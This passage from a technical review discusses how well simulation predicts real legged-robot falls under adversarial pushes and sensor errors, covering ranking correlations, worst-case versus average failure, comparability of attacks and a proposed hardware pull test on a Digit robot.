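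The beam's shape may explain part of this. The real beam had rounded edges with a radius of about 1 cm, so its flat top was only about 8 cm wide. On a simulated 8 cm beam with a 6 kg load, the success rates were 63% and 23%, which fit the hardware results better. The hardware results are also imprecise, because Ren and colleagues report the largest load carried successfully but not the number of attempts. A robot with a 40% chance of crossing would succeed at least once in three attempts 78% of the time.

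| Source | What was compared | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Orientation error that unbalances ANYmal | Between 2° and 3° | Between 2° and 3° |
| Ren and colleagues | Full controller, load on a 10 cm beam | About 90% success with 8 kg | 6 kg carried |
| Ren and colleagues | Simpler version, load on a 10 cm beam | 70% success with 8 kg | Crossed only without a load |
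| Dao and colleagues | Cassie's top speed with two swinging weights | 2.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| van Marum and colleagues | Digit's speed when commanded to walk at 1 m/s | Slightly below 1 m/s | 1.13 m/s |

In the last row, which involves no disturbance, Digit's first Single Contact controller walked 13% too fast on hardware but slightly too slowly in simulation. If a simulator is this inaccurate for ordinary walking, the push limits it predicts probably have sizeable errors too.

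Robot-arm research has better paired data, although it covers object handling rather than balance. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares matched episodes in simulation and on a real arm. Every controller succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 67 episodes with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. Part of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and therefore easier to knock out of place.

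*Colosseum V2* (2026) fits a line to success rates under various changes to a task:

simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1

A task with a real success rate of 20% would therefore score about 32% in simulation, while one at 80% would score 84%. Simulation overestimated success most on tasks where the robot did badly. But when the researchers expressed each rate as a share of the undisturbed rate, simulation and hardware differed by only 12.3 percentage points on average. If the same holds for walking robots, a simulator would predict the relative drop in a controller's performance under a disturbance better than it would predict how often the robot falls.

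Hardware can also reveal a failure that the simulator cannot reproduce. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a simulator until its sensor readings resemble recordings from the real robot. A learned controller for Digit failed completely at walking backwards on hardware, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking. The adjusted simulator did not reproduce the backward falls, and controllers retrained in it failed in the same way as before. According to the paper, the method could also match the data by making the simulated robot fall for a physically meaningless reason. Matching fall rates are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is right, and comparing the movements before the fall also helps. Shi and colleagues did this by plotting ANYmal's joint movements in the simulated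 and real falls.

### Does simulation rank controllers correctly?

A simulator could overestimate every controller's performance and still identify the best one. To test this, Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, ranked 13 versions of a walking policy, saved at different stages of training, by average reward as a real G1 robot stepped in place. They compared this ranking with rankings from simulation, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

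Results from an ordinary simulation of the same task had a correlation below 0.25 with the hardware ranking. So did results from a simulation in which each policy faced its own learned adversary, modelled on the one by Shi and colleagues. With only 13 policies, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but a true correlation of 0.7 is also plausible. The policies came from late in training and may have been almost equally good, which would make any ranking hard to predict.

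On hardware, five other policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. In simulation, Khor and Weng replaced these objects with forces of up to 20 N on the ankles and feet. The policies ranked in the same order in both tests when scored on a reward that combined several aspects of walking. When the reward covered only the torso's tilt and rotation, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.3. Five policies can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of −0.3 could easily be.

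Their proposed remedy is to make the simulated score more pessimistic. Suppose the simulated robot spends a share q(s) of its time in state s and earns reward r(s) there. They look for altered shares ρ(s) that make the average reward as low as possible:

minimise Σ ρ(s)·r(s), subject to Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

The shares must add up to 1, and k limits how far they can differ from the simulation. The resulting score gives more weight to a policy's worst moments. Using this score raised the correlation to as much as 0.55 for stepping in place, and from −0.3 to as much as 0.9 for the tilt-and-rotation reward.

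These are the best results over a range of values of k, and a tester wouldn't know the best k in advance. Khor and Weng also present a proof that the pessimistic score ranks policies at least as well as the ordinary one, but the proof has a gap. It compares upper limits on the two scores' errors and concludes that the errors themselves are in the same order. That step fails for a perfect simulator, where the ordinary score would have no error but the pessimistic one would. The method looks promising, but the evidence for it is a small experiment that measured rewards, not falls or push limits.

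### Average failures and worst cases

Even with a perfect simulator, an adversary and a random push test could give opposite verdicts on the same controller. If D(a) is the probability of push sequence a in the test, and F(a) is the chance that it makes the robot fall, a random test estimates the average

P = Σ D(a)·F(a)

while an adversary looks for the sequence with the largest F(a), however small D(a) is. A run of 1,000 random trials without a fall limits P to about 0.3%, but the largest F(a) could still be 100%.

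An attack of seven pushes in a row, each in one of eight directions, has 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, possible sequences. If only one of them topples the robot, 1,000 random sequences have about a 0.05% chance of including it. A tester would need about 6.3 million random trials for a 95% chance of finding it. An adversary can find it much sooner by learning from the robot's response to each push.

Whether that sequence matters depends on how the robot will be used. A single laboratory robot would almost never encounter it by chance, but if 10,000 robots each met 100 random sequences a day, one would fall about every two days.

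The same distinction helps explain Khor and Weng's result. They measured their real robot's average performance as it stepped in place with nobody attacking it. A controller's score against an adversary needn't predict its average performance. To test whether simulated attacks predict real weaknesses, they would have needed to attack the real robot too.

### Can attack results be compared between robots?

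An adversary that quickly topples one robot may be harmless to another. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that this limits what anyone can conclude from adversarial tests.

They begin with a tester who knows nothing about the robot. Suppose two test methods can try the same starting states and pushes but choose them in a different order or with different probabilities. If every conceivable way for the robot to respond is equally likely, both methods have the same chance, on average, of producing any given series of results:

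Σ_f P(results | f, method 1) = Σ_f P(results | f, method 2)

The sum runs over every possible robot f. Whenever a push is especially dangerous to one robot, there is another robot for which it isn't, and the differences cancel out. So a method that tries the most dangerous-looking pushes first does no better on average than one that chooses pushes at random.

The theorem is correct but has limited practical relevance, because most of those conceivable robots violate the laws of mechanics. For example, some fall only when nobody touches them. Real robots have mass, feet and motors of known strength, so a tester can make good guesses about which pushes are dangerous. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that completely unknown systems are rare in practice. The theorem also doesn't contradict the ANYmal result, because that adversary had already trained on the controller it attacked. A fair comparison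 of efficiency would count those training attempts too.

Their simulations of Cassie applied pushes to the robot's torso for one second out of every two, with forces of up to 40 N along its line of walking and 20 N sideways. One learned controller was weakest against pushes from the rear left, and another against pushes from a different direction. A test that began with the first controller's weak side would find its failures quickly but could waste many trials on the second. In one condition, a controller withstood a 20 N sideways push but fell at 10 N, so force is a poor measure of how aggressive a test is.

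The failure rate is also a poor measure of an attack, as tests with simulated cars show. A learned adversary driving the car in front caused a collision in 41% of runs, compared with 16% for a rule-based driver modelled on existing test standards. Yet in about 7% of starting conditions, the tested car was safe against the learned adversary but not against the rule-based driver. In one such case, the learned adversary changed lanes and braked too early, which gave the tested car time to stop.

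Weng and colleagues therefore define aggressiveness by the starting states from which the robot stays safe. If Φ_A is the set of safe states under test A, and Φ_B is the set under test B, then A is more aggressive only if

Φ_A ⊂ Φ_B

so that every state that is safe under A is also safe under B, and B has some additional safe states. If each test finds failures that the other misses, neither is more aggressive. This is a strict definition, but it guarantees that a robot that passes the harder test from a given state would also pass the easier one.

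To confirm that a set of states is safe, the tester starts the robot from randomly chosen states within it. If a trial fails, the tester has to shrink the set and start again. The Cassie study accepted a failure rate of 0.1% and a 0.01% risk of error, which requires 9,206 trials in a row without a failure. That is easy in simulation but unrealistic on a real biped.

Forces from different adversaries can't be used to rank learned controllers directly. If one adversary makes a robot fall with 40 N and a different adversary makes another robot fall with 60 N, the second robot isn't necessarily more robust. Both adversaries should attack both robots, and the results should include the starting states and directions in which each attack succeeded. The force limit also has to be moderate, because at 10,000 N no robot has any safe states and the test can't distinguish a good controller from a bad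 one.

### Could the worst case happen in use?

Critics can object that nobody in a warehouse will watch a robot's joints and change the direction of a push 50 times a second. If a failure happens only under such an attack, fixing it may take effort and perhaps reduce everyday performance, for little practical benefit.

Shi and colleagues reply that they kept the attacks within realistic limits. They rule out disturbances such as a 10,000 N force on a 50 kg robot, and they limit how quickly an attack can change. Their argument is strongest for the false readings, because the 3° limit came from ANYmal's measured errors. These errors tend to grow when the robot slips or someone pushes it, so large errors are most likely when the robot is already at risk of falling, and an adversary exploits roughly this combination.

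The reply is weaker for forces. The limits come from field experience, not recordings of real pushes, and a sequence can be very unlikely even if each push in it is ordinary. However, three volunteers in the contest toppled the simulated robot, so people can produce harmful sequences fast enough, although the volunteers could also override the robot's commands. People may well try to topple a robot in a public place.

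A laboratory could help settle this by recording the forces on robots in crowded corridors and restricting the adversary to sequences that resemble the recordings. Until then, a simulated force attack is good evidence that the simulated controller has a weakness, but weak evidence about how often the weakness will cause a fall.

### A hardware test of a force attack

A cheap way to disturb a robot is to use its own motors. Lyu and colleagues did this to check their force estimator, adding known torques at the shoulders, one elbow and the waist of a G1 as it walked at 0.8 m/s, both in simulation and on hardware. Software can repeat such an attack exactly and change it at every control step. But a motor pushes two parts of the robot in opposite directions and can't add momentum to the whole body as a shove does, so a force attack needs something outside the robot.

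Two copies of the hanging-weight device by van Marum and colleagues, one pulling left and the other right, would be enough to test how the timing of opposing pulls affects a Digit robot. Each could pull with 80 N for 0.3 s, close to the weakest force in their tests. Each pull has a nominal impulse of 24 N·s, so the two roughly cancel out and any extra danger comes from their timing. The robot would walk in place on a force plate, which would trigger the first pull at a chosen moment in the stride.

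The attack has to be designed around what the device can do. In simulation, the adversary would choose only which side pulls first, when in the stride the pull begins, and how long to wait before the second pull. Two sides, 20 possible moments and 20 possible delays give 800 combinations. A simulator could run each one 100 times in a few minutes, so the tester could check whether the adversary had found the worst combination.

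On hardware, the laboratory would compare the attack with pulls of the same strength and duration at random times. If the robot falls in 50% of attacks and 10% of random pulls, 25 trials of each kind give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester should fix these numbers in advance and mix the two kinds of trial in random order, so that warm motors or a low battery affect both equally. A slack safety rope would catch the robot, and a load cell in the rope would let the tester define a fall objectively, for example as the moment when the rope carries a fifth of the robot's weight.

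Each pulling rope needs a load cell too, because the tension drops when the robot gives way. Motion capture would record the robot's movement on the same clock as the load cells and the force plate. Afterwards, the tester would apply the measured forces to the simulated robot. If the simulated robot falls but the real one stayed up, the simulator models the robot or the floor incorrectly. If neither falls, the ropes probably failed to reproduce the planned attack, and the tester should improve the device before drawing conclusions about the controller.
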